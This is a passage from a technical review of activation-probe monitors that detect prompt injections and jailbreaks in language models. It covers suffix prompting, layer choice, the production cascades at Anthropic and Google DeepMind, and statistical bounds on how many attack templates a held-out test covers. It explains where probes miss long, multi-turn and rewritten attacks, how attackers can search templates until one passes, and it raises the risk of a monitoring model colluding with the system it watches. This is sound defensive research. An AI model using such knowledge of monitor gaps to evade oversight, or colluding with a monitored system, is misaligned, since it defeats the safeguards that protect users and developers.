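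Typos lowered the detection rate much less than a change of dataset did. Across the seven held-out datasets, typos near the end reduced the linear probe's average detection rate from 38.9% to 35.4%. The drop was larger where the probe had been working, such as on SafeGuard, where the rate fell from 93.5% to 85.4%. On AgentDojo, the probe caught only 0.5% of attacks even without typos.

### Adding text after the message

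David and colleagues added about 30 neutral tokens after the user's message and retrained the linear probe on the last one, to move the readout away from the typos. The model caches its computations for the message, so it only has to process the added tokens. It discards them before replying, so they don't affect the reply.

With this suffix, the probe detected 98.7% of attacks with errors near the end, up from 85.4% without it. Training the probe on misspelled prompts instead, without a suffix, gave a detection rate of 93.8%. The suffix also helped on clean prompts from new datasets, raising accuracy from 77.5% to 81.5% and detection at a 1% false positive rate from 38.9% to 47.2%. A linear probe with a suffix therefore did about as well as the attention and MultiMax probes without one.

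The suffix added less than 4 milliseconds to a single request. It increased the time for a batch of 32 short prompts by 35%, from about 201 to 272 milliseconds, but with prompts of about 1,500 tokens the increase was only 3%.

### Asking the model to classify the input

If neutral text helps, a relevant question might help more. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested this at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. They put the passage to be checked in a new prompt with a question about it, such as whether it contained violence, and trained a logistic regression on the activation just before the model's yes-or-no answer. They call this prompted probing.

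Prompting helped most when training examples were scarce. Tillman and Mossing also tested it on two categories of content under two shifts, one between English and other languages and one between conversations and single texts. Among probes that did equally well on familiar data, the prompted ones matched or beat ordinary last-token probes in all four cases, though they call the evidence somewhat mixed. These tests are milder than LODO because all the passages come from the same labelled collection.

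Prompted probing needs a second pass through the conversation, though one pass can serve several categories if the question comes only at the end. Tillman and Mossing warn that a model might treat the monitoring question as a cue to collude with the system it is monitoring and label unsafe output as safe. Ordinary probes avoid this risk because they add no prompt.

*Prompted to Discriminate*, by David and Fomin, combines the question with the cached suffix, which removes the second pass. They compared seven suffixes of similar length on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to find out which part of the instruction matters. The table shows how each suffix changed the AUROC of a linear probe on the last suffix token, in points out of 100, averaged over nine held-out datasets that contain attacks.

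| Text added after the message | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| A request for a decision, without a set format | +2.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Classify the input by grammar | +2.0 | +0.9 | +2.3 |
| Classify the input by length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify the input as A or B, with no definitions | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
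| Classify the input as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Undefined labels worked nearly as well as meaningful ones, so the better ranking doesn't depend on naming the attack. David and Fomin conclude that the classification format produces the gain. Their statistical test supports equivalence on Llama and Gemma, but it allows a difference of two points, which is about half the gain. Classifying by length made the Llama probe worse, so the format doesn't always help.

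Part of the improvement comes from adding any text at all. On Llama, the request to read carefully raised AUROC by about 1.9 points across eight of the nine datasets, compared with 4.2 points for the malicious-or-benign suffix. It showed no average gain across all nine only because AUROC on Mosscap fell from 0.828 to 0.634.

Meaningful labels matter much more at a strict threshold. The next table shows the average share of attacks caught at a 1% false-positive rate.

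| Suffix | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 30% | 18% |
| A or B | 22% | 34% | 35% |
| Malicious or benign | 51% | 35% | 42% |

Operators who use a strict threshold should therefore name the real categories. David and Fomin consider the size of this benefit uncertain, because detection at a single threshold varies a lot.

They do not claim that the probe detects harmfulness itself, that the suffix closes the gap between familiar and new datasets, or that classification has a special benefit on Qwen. Their prompts are all single chat messages, so they call any extension to tool calls or longer conversations a conjecture.

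Their explanation for the gain fits Gemma better than Llama. In Gemma, the directions that separate attacks from harmless prompts differ greatly between datasets, but adding a suffix nearly aligns them. When a direction is built from the other datasets and tested on a held-out one, the suffix raises its AUROC from 0.74 to 0.93. In Llama, that AUROC was already 0.93 without a suffix, yet the probe still gained 3.8 points.

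Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found a similar effect with probes that separate true statements from false ones. When they asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge each statement, a probe trained on two-step arithmetic transferred to simple facts with a mean AUROC of 0.96. Transfer was weak without the question. Probes trained without the question did not work reliably on prompts that included it, so a developer who adopts a suffix has to retrain the probe.

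### How much the layer mattered

*Latent Undertow* compared probe designs at a fixed layer, so its comparison does not show the effect of depth. David and Fomin tested two late layers in each model, using four probe designs that pool over all tokens. The table gives their AUROCs on held-out datasets, averaged over the four designs.

| Model and layer | No suffix | Malicious-or-benign suffix |
|---|---|---|
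| Llama, layer 27 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| Llama, layer 31 | 0.928 | 0.946 |
| Qwen, layer 27 | 0.956 | 0.957 |
| Qwen, layer 31 | 0.949 | 0.954 |
| Gemma, layer 40 | 0.950 | 0.961 |
| Gemma, layer 47 | 0.921 | 0.948 |

The shallower of the two layers did better on every model, with or without the suffix. On Gemma, moving from layer 47 to layer 40 improved the average as much as adding the suffix at layer 47 did. The suffix helped much less at layer 40, so some of its benefit at layer 47 may have been making up for a poor choice of layer.

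The choice of design had an effect of similar size. At layer 31 of Llama, the four pooling probes had AUROCs of 0.920 to 0.934 without a suffix, compared with 0.898 for the single-token linear probe. With the malicious-or-benign suffix, the pooling probes had AUROCs of 0.938 to 0.953 and the linear probe had 0.936. A developer who already uses the suffix therefore gains at most about 0.02 AUROC by switching to a pooling probe on this model.

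Both layers are late in each model, so these results can't show how an early layer would do. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* tested layers 4, 12, 18 and 24. Its linear probe's held-out AUROC stayed between 0.948 and 0.972 across those layers, while one of its MLPs ranged from 0.810 to 0.955. Layer mattered a great deal for the truth probes that Poulis and colleagues trained on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." At layers 4 to 10 of Llama's 32, these probes ranked similar statements almost perfectly but ranked negated ones almost exactly backwards. By the middle layers, they ranked both kinds correctly.

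## Probes built for production at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both built probes to monitor their own commercial models. These probes must run on every request, add very little computation and almost never flag an ordinary user. Google DeepMind's probes use a single layer halfway up the model, while Anthropic's latest probe uses every layer at once.

### The cost of checking every request

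Anthropic's earlier safeguard used separate language models to check prompts and responses. This raised compute costs by 23.7%, according to Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues then looked for monitors that would use less compute by reusing the main model's activations (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, 2025).

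A linear probe that reads L layers with d numbers each needs about 2Ld operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each number. A separate language model with N parameters needs about 2N. Anthropic's researchers work through an example in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, with an all-layer probe on Gemma-3-27B and a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters:

- Probe: 2 × 46 layers × 4,096 numbers ≈ 377,000 operations per token
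- Separate classifier: 2 × 4 billion = 8 billion operations per token

The probe uses about 21,000 times less compute, or almost 16,000 times less after correcting the layer count to Gemma-3-27B's actual 62. A single-layer probe would need only about 8,000 operations, but both probes use negligible compute next to running the model, so saving compute is no reason to read only one layer.

During training, each additional layer increases the space needed to store activations. Google DeepMind's researchers save their single-layer activations to disk, which lets them try new probe designs quickly. Anthropic's researchers found it faster to recompute activations during training than to move stored ones.

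Both companies also use probes as the first stage of a cascade, in which the probe checks everything and passes suspicious cases to a language model. Cunningham and colleagues write the cost for harmless traffic as

C = C₁ + f · C₂

where C₁ is the cost of the probe, C₂ the cost of the second stage and f the share of harmless inputs that the probe passes on. If the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the second stage costs as much as the main model, and f is 5%, the total is 5.1%. Their best cascades cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold without a significant loss of performance. Anthropic's production system passes on about 5.5% of traffic and costs roughly an eighth as much as a similar cascade with a small language model as its first stage.

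Google DeepMind's researchers combined a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, passing 8% of queries to Flash. The combination had a lower error rate than either model alone, though the error bars are wide. They also mention a cascade that beats Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. That figure must come from a different setting, because sending 8% of similar queries to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them.

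In a simple cascade, an attack that the probe scores as harmless never reaches the second stage, so even a strong language model there can't catch attacks that use a new template if the probe misses them.

### From short prompts to a million tokens

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes probes that Google DeepMind's researchers trained on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training data consisted mainly of short prompts. The researchers made long prompts by combining a short request with code from several public repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, the harmful request came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

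The researchers used no long prompts for training or for setting the threshold, except that they also trained one attention probe on them. The table shows how often each design missed attacks and how often it flagged long harmless prompts.

| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
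| Linear, moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| MultiMax | 15.3% | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The mean fails because a short request contributes almost nothing to an average over 900,000 tokens. An attention probe can give the request more weight, but it too has to divide its weight among all the tokens. It first passes each activation through a small network, producing a vector y, and then each of its heads computes

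score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

where q and v are learned vectors and both sums run over every token j. Suppose a harmful request takes up 20 tokens, all with the same value of q·y, and every other token has a q·y of 0. In a prompt of 200 tokens, the request gets half the total weight if its q·y is ln(180/20), or about 2.2. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, it would need a q·y of about 10.7. A probe trained on short prompts has little reason to learn such a large gap.

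MultiMax avoids the division because it adds up only each head's highest value of v·yⱼ. Other tokens can't dilute that value, so MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks. But each extra token gives a harmless prompt another chance to get a high score. If one harmless token in 10 million scored above the threshold at random, a harmless prompt would be flagged 0.01% of the time at 1,000 tokens and nearly 9% of the time at 900,000. In practice, a MultiMax probe with 20 heads instead of ten flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

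The moving-average probe, which comes from Cunningham and colleagues, has the same trouble. They trained a linear probe on mean activations and then updated a running score at each token:

eₜ = 0.5sₜ + 0.5eₜ₋₁

Here sₜ is the probe's score for token t, and the highest value of e becomes the score for the whole prompt. If e is 0.05 and the next token scores 0.95, e rises to 0.5. A second token at 0.95 raises it to about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.6, one stray token can't trigger the monitor but two in a row can, and a long codebase has many places where that could happen.

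Google DeepMind's rolling-mean attention probe computes an attention-weighted average over each window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest result. The weights in a window depend only on those ten tokens, so a request gets the same weighting in a long prompt as in a short one. The averaging also limits the effect of a stray token. The probe kept false positives and false negatives low on long prompts, even though it was not trained on any.

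Training on long prompts also works, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations did not fit in the chips' memory. The researchers think better pooling is the cheaper solution.

Testing on the same kind of data used for training would not have revealed the attention probe's weakness. When Google DeepMind's researchers compared probes this way on ordinary text-classification tasks with Gemma-2-9B, the attention, MultiMax and rolling-mean probes all had a median AUROC of about 0.98, with the attention probe slightly ahead.

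### Multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks

The Gemini study also includes shifts other than length. The multi-turn attacks begin innocently and become malicious over several messages, while the harmless conversations discuss security. The researchers created the known jailbreaks by applying published attack templates to the short harmful requests. They created the rewritten attacks by having Gemini 2.5 Pro turn the same kind of request into part of a story. The training data contained no known jailbreaks or rewritten attacks.

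| Monitor | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean over tokens | 63.3% | 8.2% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear, moving average | 5.4% | 75.4% | 3.0% | 14.2% |
| Attention | 35.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 43.4% |
| MultiMax | 30.5% | 3.3% | 5.2% | 44.8% |
| Rolling-mean attention | 26.3% | 11.5% | 2.4% | 42.5% |
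| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 29.3% | 4.9% | 3.3% | 35.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify | 13.5% | 19.7% | 8.7% | 20.7% |

The rolling-mean probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 42.5% of rewritten attacks. Both are unseen ways of presenting a cyberattack request, so a developer who tested only the known jailbreaks would greatly overestimate how well the probe transfers.

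The low figure for known jailbreaks is also a little suspicious. The same probe missed 8.6% of the plain requests, so putting a request in a jailbreak template made it easier to detect. This may be because the templates look unlike ordinary prompts, in which case the probe might also flag harmless requests inside them. The training data included harmless security questions, but these share the attacks' topic, not their templates. The study did not test harmless requests in the jailbreak templates, such as a question about resetting one's own password.

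The multi-turn results include more data on attacks than on harmless conversations. The false-positive rates are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests a set of only 61 harmless conversations. If so, the attention probe's 3.3% and the rolling-mean probe's 11.5% differ by five conversations. The moving-average probe's 75.4% is too high to be explained by the small sample, and it makes that probe's low miss rate of 5.4% much less impressive.

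To choose thresholds, the researchers weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic at 50, missed attacks at 5 and false alarms on harmless security questions at 2. They used the same weights to combine each monitor's test errors into a single figure for ranking. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest combined error, at 2.04%, and the rolling-mean probe had 2.64%. Applying the stated weights to the separate error rates gives about 3.1% and 4.2% instead, so the separate rates are a safer guide than the combined figure. The researchers also write that a variant of the rolling-mean probe outperformed every language model, but both Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro rank ahead of it in their results table.

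The choice of probe design affected the combined error much more than the choice of training run. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. This lowered the combined error by 0.8 percentage points on average, and by 0.3 for the median design. A typical run of the best design had a combined error almost 4 points lower than a typical run of the mean-pooled linear probe.

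The researchers conclude that broad transfer requires both a suitable architecture and diverse training data. The evidence for architecture is good, at least for transfer to long prompts. The only direct test of data diversity compares the attention probe trained with and without long prompts. Adding them nearly eliminated its misses on long attacks and reduced its misses on multi-turn and rewritten attacks by 7 to 8 points. But false alarms on ordinary traffic also rose, so a lower effective threshold may explain part of the gain on those other attacks. The training set contained only 41 multi-turn attacks, and the researchers did not test the same probe without them.

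Better probe designs and more varied data did not substantially reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence. The researchers regard these adaptive attacks as an unsolved problem.

### Training a probe on every layer

Anthropic's probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* monitors a conversation while the model is writing its response. At each token, it joins the activations from all layers into one long list, ψ, and computes a score z = w·ψ + b. A model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer would give the probe 188,416 weights. The probe can therefore combine information from early and late layers without anyone having to choose between them.

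Each training label applies to a whole exchange, meaning a prompt and its response. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless chemistry question and only one goes on to dangerous instructions, ordinary training would label every token of that exchange harmful and every token of the other harmless. The probe could then do no better than give the shared opening a 50% chance of being harmful, even though nothing harmful has happened yet.

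Anthropic's researchers changed the training in two ways. They first average each score with the 15 before it:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Logit smoothing over a 16-token window keeps a stray token from triggering an alarm. (A logit is a score before the sigmoid turns it into a probability.) Larger and smaller windows both did worse. When the probe is in use, a moving average replaces the window because it requires storing only one number.

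The second change concerns how much each token counts in training. The softmax-weighted loss is

loss = Σ wₜ · BCE(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σ exp(z̄ₖ)

BCE (binary cross-entropy) is the −ln p that Qin and colleagues averaged in their log-loss, and y is the exchange's label. The weights wₜ add up to 1 and are largest at the positions the probe scores as most likely harmful. The next table uses an invented exchange with three positions, whose smoothed scores are −3, −2 and 3.

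| | First position | Second position | Third position | Plain average | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.991 | | |
| BCE if the exchange is harmful | 3.05 | 2.13 | 0.05 | 1.74 | 0.07 |
| BCE if the exchange is harmless | 0.05 | 0.13 | 3.05 | 1.07 | 3.02 |

If the exchange is harmful, the probe is right to give low scores to the harmless opening and a high score to the harmful part. The plain average loss is still high because of the opening, while the weighted loss is close to zero. If the exchange is harmless, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and the weighted loss is almost three times the plain average. This is appropriate because a single alarm would stop the whole response.

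In Anthropic's tests, each change reduced the number of successful attacks, and the two together worked best. Using more than about a quarter of the training data brought no further improvement, apparently because a linear probe could learn little from more examples from the same synthetic source.

### Attack success with fewer layers

The researchers then varied how many layers the probe on Claude Sonnet 4 could read. The attack success rate was about 1.4% when the probe read all the layers, and higher whenever it read fewer.

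The test data were about 7,000 exchanges in which human red-teamers (people hired or rewarded for trying to break a system) sought information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful if the response was harmful and the probe never flagged it. The researchers cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover the lengths in the Gemini study. They set each probe's threshold to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat.

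That threshold makes the comparison between probes fair on ordinary traffic, but not necessarily on harmless questions close to the forbidden subject. The researchers mention that the all-layer probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their language-model classifiers did. The probe might therefore flag far more than 0.1% of a chemistry student's questions.

The ablation is decent evidence that reading several layers helps against real attacks in one domain. The red-teamers who produced the test exchanges had contributed nothing to the training data, so the probe couldn't score well by recognising their individual habits. But their attacks may still have used templates seen in training, because different red-teamers can use the same published jailbreak and Anthropic's synthetic training data already included many jailbreak templates.

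Like Doda's single recall figure, the overall success rate doesn't show whether one template always works. If the 1.4% rate applies to all 7,000 exchanges, it represents 98 exchanges, which could all share one template.

It is also unclear why the extra layers help. They may carry different information, or the probe may benefit from having many more weights. Sim and Park avoided some of this ambiguity by reducing each layer to a few numbers. They also compared familiar benchmarks with held-out ones, which Anthropic's ablation did not do. The ablation varies the number of layers, so it provides little evidence on whether one deep layer would transfer better than one shallow layer.

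Cunningham and colleagues came closer to testing depth. In their early experiments, the quality of linear probes stayed high up to the final layer, so they tried retraining only the last layers of a model as a classifier. Retraining one layer worked about as well as a separate classifier a quarter of the model's size, and retraining two, four, eight or 16 layers brought no clear improvement.

### Red-teamers who did not know about the probes

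Cunningham and colleagues trained their monitors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them seeking information about biological weapons. They tested the monitors on two kinds of attack. About 4,000 prompts disguised a fixed set of dangerous questions with transformations such as ciphers and jailbreak templates. The training data included some of these transformations but not others, and the results don't separate the two. Another 2,500 prompts were written by red-teamers and had drawn a harmful response from a model.

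The researchers measured performance with a version of AUROC that covers only false-positive rates from 0.1% to 10% and weights each tenfold range equally. On this measure, the moving-average probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. A suffix probe, which reads the last token of an added question about biological weapons, also did about as well as that classifier. The researchers roughly estimated that the suffix adds 3% to the compute needed to run the model and the moving average adds 0.1%. The probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier.

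Performance on the training distribution was again a poor guide to transfer, this time because it underestimated it. Models with only their last layers retrained had much higher validation loss than fully retrained models that did equally well on the test attacks. A developer choosing by validation loss would have rejected a monitor that needed little compute and transferred well. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the larger model's representations help with unfamiliar attacks in a way that doesn't show up on familiar examples.

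The red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models without knowing that the probes existed, and the probes ran on models from the older Claude 3 Sonnet family. Cunningham and colleagues therefore warn that probes could be less robust than separate classifiers under direct attack, partly because a probe depends on the same model the attacker is trying to manipulate. They also caution that a cascade that looks safe on a fixed set of attacks may still be vulnerable if attackers can find prompts that reliably get past its first stage. They say that before deployment, monitors need to be tested against attackers who target them.

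Anthropic later ran a test of this kind on its production system, in which an all-layer probe screens every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the probe's score is high enough, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 also checks the exchange, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe with a language-model classifier helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. On the earlier collection of red-team attacks, the probe's scores correlated less with a language-model classifier's scores than two such classifiers' scores did with each other.

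Red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts on the production system over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious vulnerability, which Anthropic defines as an attack that gets detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The earlier cascade, which had no probe, had five in 569,000 attempts. The rate fell from 0.0088 to 0.0051 per thousand attempts, but these counts are too small to show an improvement. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding one or none would be about 48%. The results show that adding the probe made the system much cheaper to run without an obvious loss of robustness. Because the tests covered the whole system, they don't show how well the probe would work alone.

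The production system refused 0.05% of real traffic in a month-long trial, compared with 0.38% reported for Anthropic's first classifiers. Most of that reduction came before the probe was added, since Anthropic's later version of the original design refused 0.073%. The cascade without a probe refused 0.036%, slightly less than the production system.

Both companies now use probes commercially. Google DeepMind's researchers say their findings informed the probes in Gemini products. According to NeuralTrust, an AI security company, the cyber safeguards on Claude Opus 5 have the same two-stage structure, in which an activation probe screens all traffic and a language-model classifier checks the conversations the probe flags.

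## How much coverage a held-out test can support

A test with many prompts may cover few kinds of attack, because many prompts can share one template.

The table compares the main tests by what the researchers left out of training, such as a whole dataset or attack method. It omits Mitra's prefilling results, which have been withdrawn.

| Study | Held out | Units | Layer and how chosen | Matched harmless inputs |
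|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirch and colleagues | One attack at a time | 10 | No breakdown by layer | No, the negatives are failed attacks |
| Doda | All jailbreak templates | Number of templates not stated (900 prompts) | Not stated | No |
| Qin and colleagues | Five of six injection types | 6 | Attention heads from all layers, selected in training | No |
| Kale and Vishwanath | Two of four applications | 6 pairs | Nearest the middle among layers that tied on training applications | Yes |
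| Devbunova | Two combinations of format and context | 2 | Ten layers compared | Yes |
| Sim and Park | One benchmark at a time | 7 | All layers | Not as a separate test |
| Fomin | One dataset at a time | 17 | Last of 32 on Llama-3.1-8B, as a default | No |
| David and colleagues | One dataset at a time | 29, of which 7 have both classes | Last of 32, following Fomin | No |
| Google DeepMind | Long prompts, multi-turn attacks, known jailbreaks, rewritten attacks | 4 kinds of shift | One layer, halfway up | For long and multi-turn prompts only |
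| Anthropic | Red-teamers who contributed no training data | About 7,000 exchanges | All layers | No |

### Why the results differ

Few of these tests can compare depths, because most of the probes used every layer or a single layer fixed in advance. Devbunova, Kale and Vishwanath, and Fomin did compare single layers on held-out material, and none found that the deepest layer was reliably the best.

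The studies mostly agree that scores on familiar prompts predict transfer poorly, but they differ on how much performance a probe loses. The ranking performance of Qin and colleagues' probes did not drop, while one of Fomin's probes missed every attack in InjecAgent. This is probably mainly because they held out such different things. Qin and colleagues' six injection types all end with the same suffix, whereas Fomin's datasets differ in source, format and the attacker's goal. The harmless inputs also differed, and attacks are easier to detect when the harmless inputs look nothing like them. Kirch and colleagues set a harder task than either, since their probes had to predict whether an attack would succeed.

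Even within one study, the choice of held-out datasets can affect overall accuracy more than the choice of probe design. David and colleagues' five designs had overall accuracies within 5 percentage points of each other, but each design's accuracy varied between datasets with a standard deviation of 25 to 30 points. With a standard deviation of 28 points, the standard error is about 11 points for an average over seven datasets and about 5 points for an average over all 29.

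### Three hundred prompts or six templates

Suppose a probe catches all 300 attacks in a test that puts 50 harmful requests into each of six held-out templates. Neither this example nor the calculations based on it come from the probe studies.

If the 300 prompts were independent and the probe's true miss rate were q, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − q)^300. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the value of q at which that chance falls to 5%:

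q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the same formula to safety benchmarks. If a model produces no harmful output on 520 independent prompts, the upper bound on its rate of harmful output is 0.57%.

But prompts in the same template aren't independent. If a role-play frame hides one request from the probe, it will probably hide many of the other 49. In the extreme case, the probe catches either every request in a template or none of them. The test then has six results instead of 300, and the bound on the share of templates missed is

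1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39%

If 39% of all templates defeated the probe, a test on six randomly drawn templates would still find no failures 5% of the time. If 20% defeated it, the test would find no failures 26% of the time.

Testing more requests per template can't lower the 39% bound. Lowering it to 20% takes 14 templates with no failures, 10% takes 29, and 5% takes 59. If the probe fails on one template, a 5% bound takes 93 templates.

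Statisticians have long known about this mistake. According to *GYROval* (2026), the ecologist Hurlbert called it "sacrificial pseudoreplication", which means pooling repeated measurements of one experimental unit as if they were separate replicates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured its effect on language-model benchmarks. Allowing for questions that share a passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage. Similar corrections made the standard error 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The effect of clustering therefore has to be measured for each kind of test.

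### Between the two extremes

Real probes usually fall between the extremes, catching some requests in a template and missing others. The design effect, which comes from survey sampling, gives a rough idea of how much information the prompts then carry:

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the number per template, and ρ is the intra-cluster correlation, which is 0 if the result for one prompt doesn't help predict the others in its template and 1 if it determines them all. With m = 50 and ρ = 0.5, the divisor is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so 300 prompts provide about as much information as 12 independent ones.

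*DiagnosticIQ* (2026) tests language models on maintenance questions, with about 45 questions generated from each rule. Results on questions from the same rule were highly correlated, with ρ between 0.87 and 0.91 across 30 models, so thousands of questions provided only as much information as about 130 independent ones. Accounting for this correlation widened the 95% interval around a score of 75% from ±1.2 to ±7.5 percentage points.

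The probe studies don't report ρ, but Fomin's results allow a rough estimate. When he held out each of his six all-attack datasets in turn, detection rates on Llama-3.1-8B ranged from 43% to 99%. Dividing the variance of those rates (0.045) by the variance of a single prompt's result at the average rate (0.20) gives a ρ of about 0.2. ρ might well be higher for a single template than for a whole dataset, because prompts from one template have more in common.

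Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the formula for an exact bound, since the design effect describes the variance of an average and not the chance of seeing no misses. She recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own miss rate, drawn from a distribution around an overall average μ. For ρ = 0.5, the chance of catching all 50 requests in a new template works out as

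(1 − μ)(1 − μ/2)(1 − μ/3) … (1 − μ/50)

The upper bound is about 11%, the value of μ at which the sixth power of this product is 5%. The next table gives the bounds for other values of ρ.

| ρ | Effective sample size | Bound if that size goes into the exact formula | Bound from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.2 | 28 | 10% | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 22% | 11% |
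| 0.9 | 7 | 36% | 30% |
| 1 | 6 | 39% | 39% |

The shortcut gives about twice the model's bound at moderate values of ρ, so Kaur's warning matters in practice. The model's bound ranges from 1% to 39% depending on ρ, and a test with no misses can't narrow that range because it has no variation from which to estimate ρ. The tester has to assume a value or take one from a test in which the probe missed some attacks.

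The usual software doesn't solve this problem. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, has a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters. This works when the results vary, but if the probe caught everything, every resample contains no misses and the interval for the miss rate runs from 0% to 0%. Miller's clustered standard error is also zero when there are no misses. Having too few clusters is a problem even when there are some misses. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as the usual minimum for cluster-adjusted errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that standard intervals fail on small clustered tests and instead uses a Bayesian model that, like the beta-binomial, gives each cluster its own success rate.

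The better solution is to spread the same prompts over more templates. If the 300 attacks used 60 templates with five requests each, and the probe caught them all, the bound on the share of templates missed entirely would fall from 39% to 4.9%. With ρ = 0.5, the bound on the average miss rate would fall from 11% to 2.2%. But five requests give only a very rough detection rate for any one template, so a developer might test many templates with a few requests each and then add requests to those with a miss.

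All these calculations ignore a second kind of dependence. If the same 50 requests appear in all six templates, a request that is easy for the probe to classify in one will be easy in all six. Using different requests in each template avoids this but makes the templates harder to compare.

### Applying the bounds to published tests

A held-out test can support much weaker claims about coverage when it counts attack families instead of individual attacks. Nayan and colleagues' leakage detector missed only about one of roughly 4,000 attacks from four families, each held out in turn. Counting attacks gives an upper bound of about 0.1% on the miss rate. The detector passed on all four families, but four passes out of four still give an upper bound of 53% on the share of families that would fail.

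Qin and colleagues ran 120 transfer tests but used only six injection types. Even if the six count as separate units, the bound is 39%. If they count as one family because of their shared suffix, the bound is 1 − 0.05, or 95%, so the tests provide almost no information about other families.

A developer who runs leave-one-out tests and then trains a final probe on every family has no held-out result for that probe, though it will usually be somewhat better than the tested probes because it has seen more families. The tests evaluate the training procedure, and they aren't fully independent because any two of the tested probes share most of their training data.

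### Attackers do not pick templates at random

All these bounds assume that the held-out templates are random draws from the attacks the probe will face. Miller makes this assumption explicitly when he treats a benchmark's questions as a sample from a much larger, unseen population. The assumption is hard to defend for attack templates, because researchers mostly take them from public collections of known attacks, many of them already patched.

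Kaur shows that without an assumption linking the test to real use, a clean test places no limit on the failure rate in deployment. Suppose a probe always misses one attack family, which supplies 0.1% of the prompts a tester might draw but 90% of real attacks. A test of 300 independent prompts would include none from that family 74% of the time. The probe would then make no errors on the test but miss 90% of the attacks in deployment.

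She also compared two attack benchmarks, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts were over three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Most of those users weren't attacking anything, which weakens the evidence, as Kaur acknowledges. She says that, to her knowledge, no large public collection of real attack traffic exists for comparison. The finding still suggests that the two benchmarks cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of prompts, so counting them as two separate units would probably overstate their coverage.

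Attackers can also try many templates until one works. Suppose 5% of templates get past a probe, the upper bound supported by a test of 59 templates with no misses. Someone who tries 20 templates at random then has a 64% chance of finding at least one that works. If 39% get past, five tries give a 92% chance. A skilled attacker would do better than random by using each result to adjust the next attempt.

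Red-teaming tests this kind of search directly, but its trials are easy to overcount. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the response to the one before, has run one trial in Kaur's terms. A second trial requires starting again with a different person or random seed and no shared notes. The 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's production system therefore amount to far fewer independent trials, but they are still a much more realistic test than a fixed list of templates.

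### Choosing a layer and keeping a final test

In a sound test, researchers sort the attack templates into families before training any probes. If they are unsure whether two groups of templates are separate families, it's safer to merge them, because splitting one family makes the test look broader than it is.

Suppose a developer has 20 families. One workable plan is to set six aside and use the other 14 for training and for choosing the layer:

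1. For each layer, train a probe on 13 of the 14 families and test it on the one left out. Repeat this for all 14.
2. Choose the layer by a rule fixed in advance, such as the best average detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, with ties going to the layer nearest the middle.
3. Train a new probe at that layer on all 14 families.
4. Test it once on the six families set aside.

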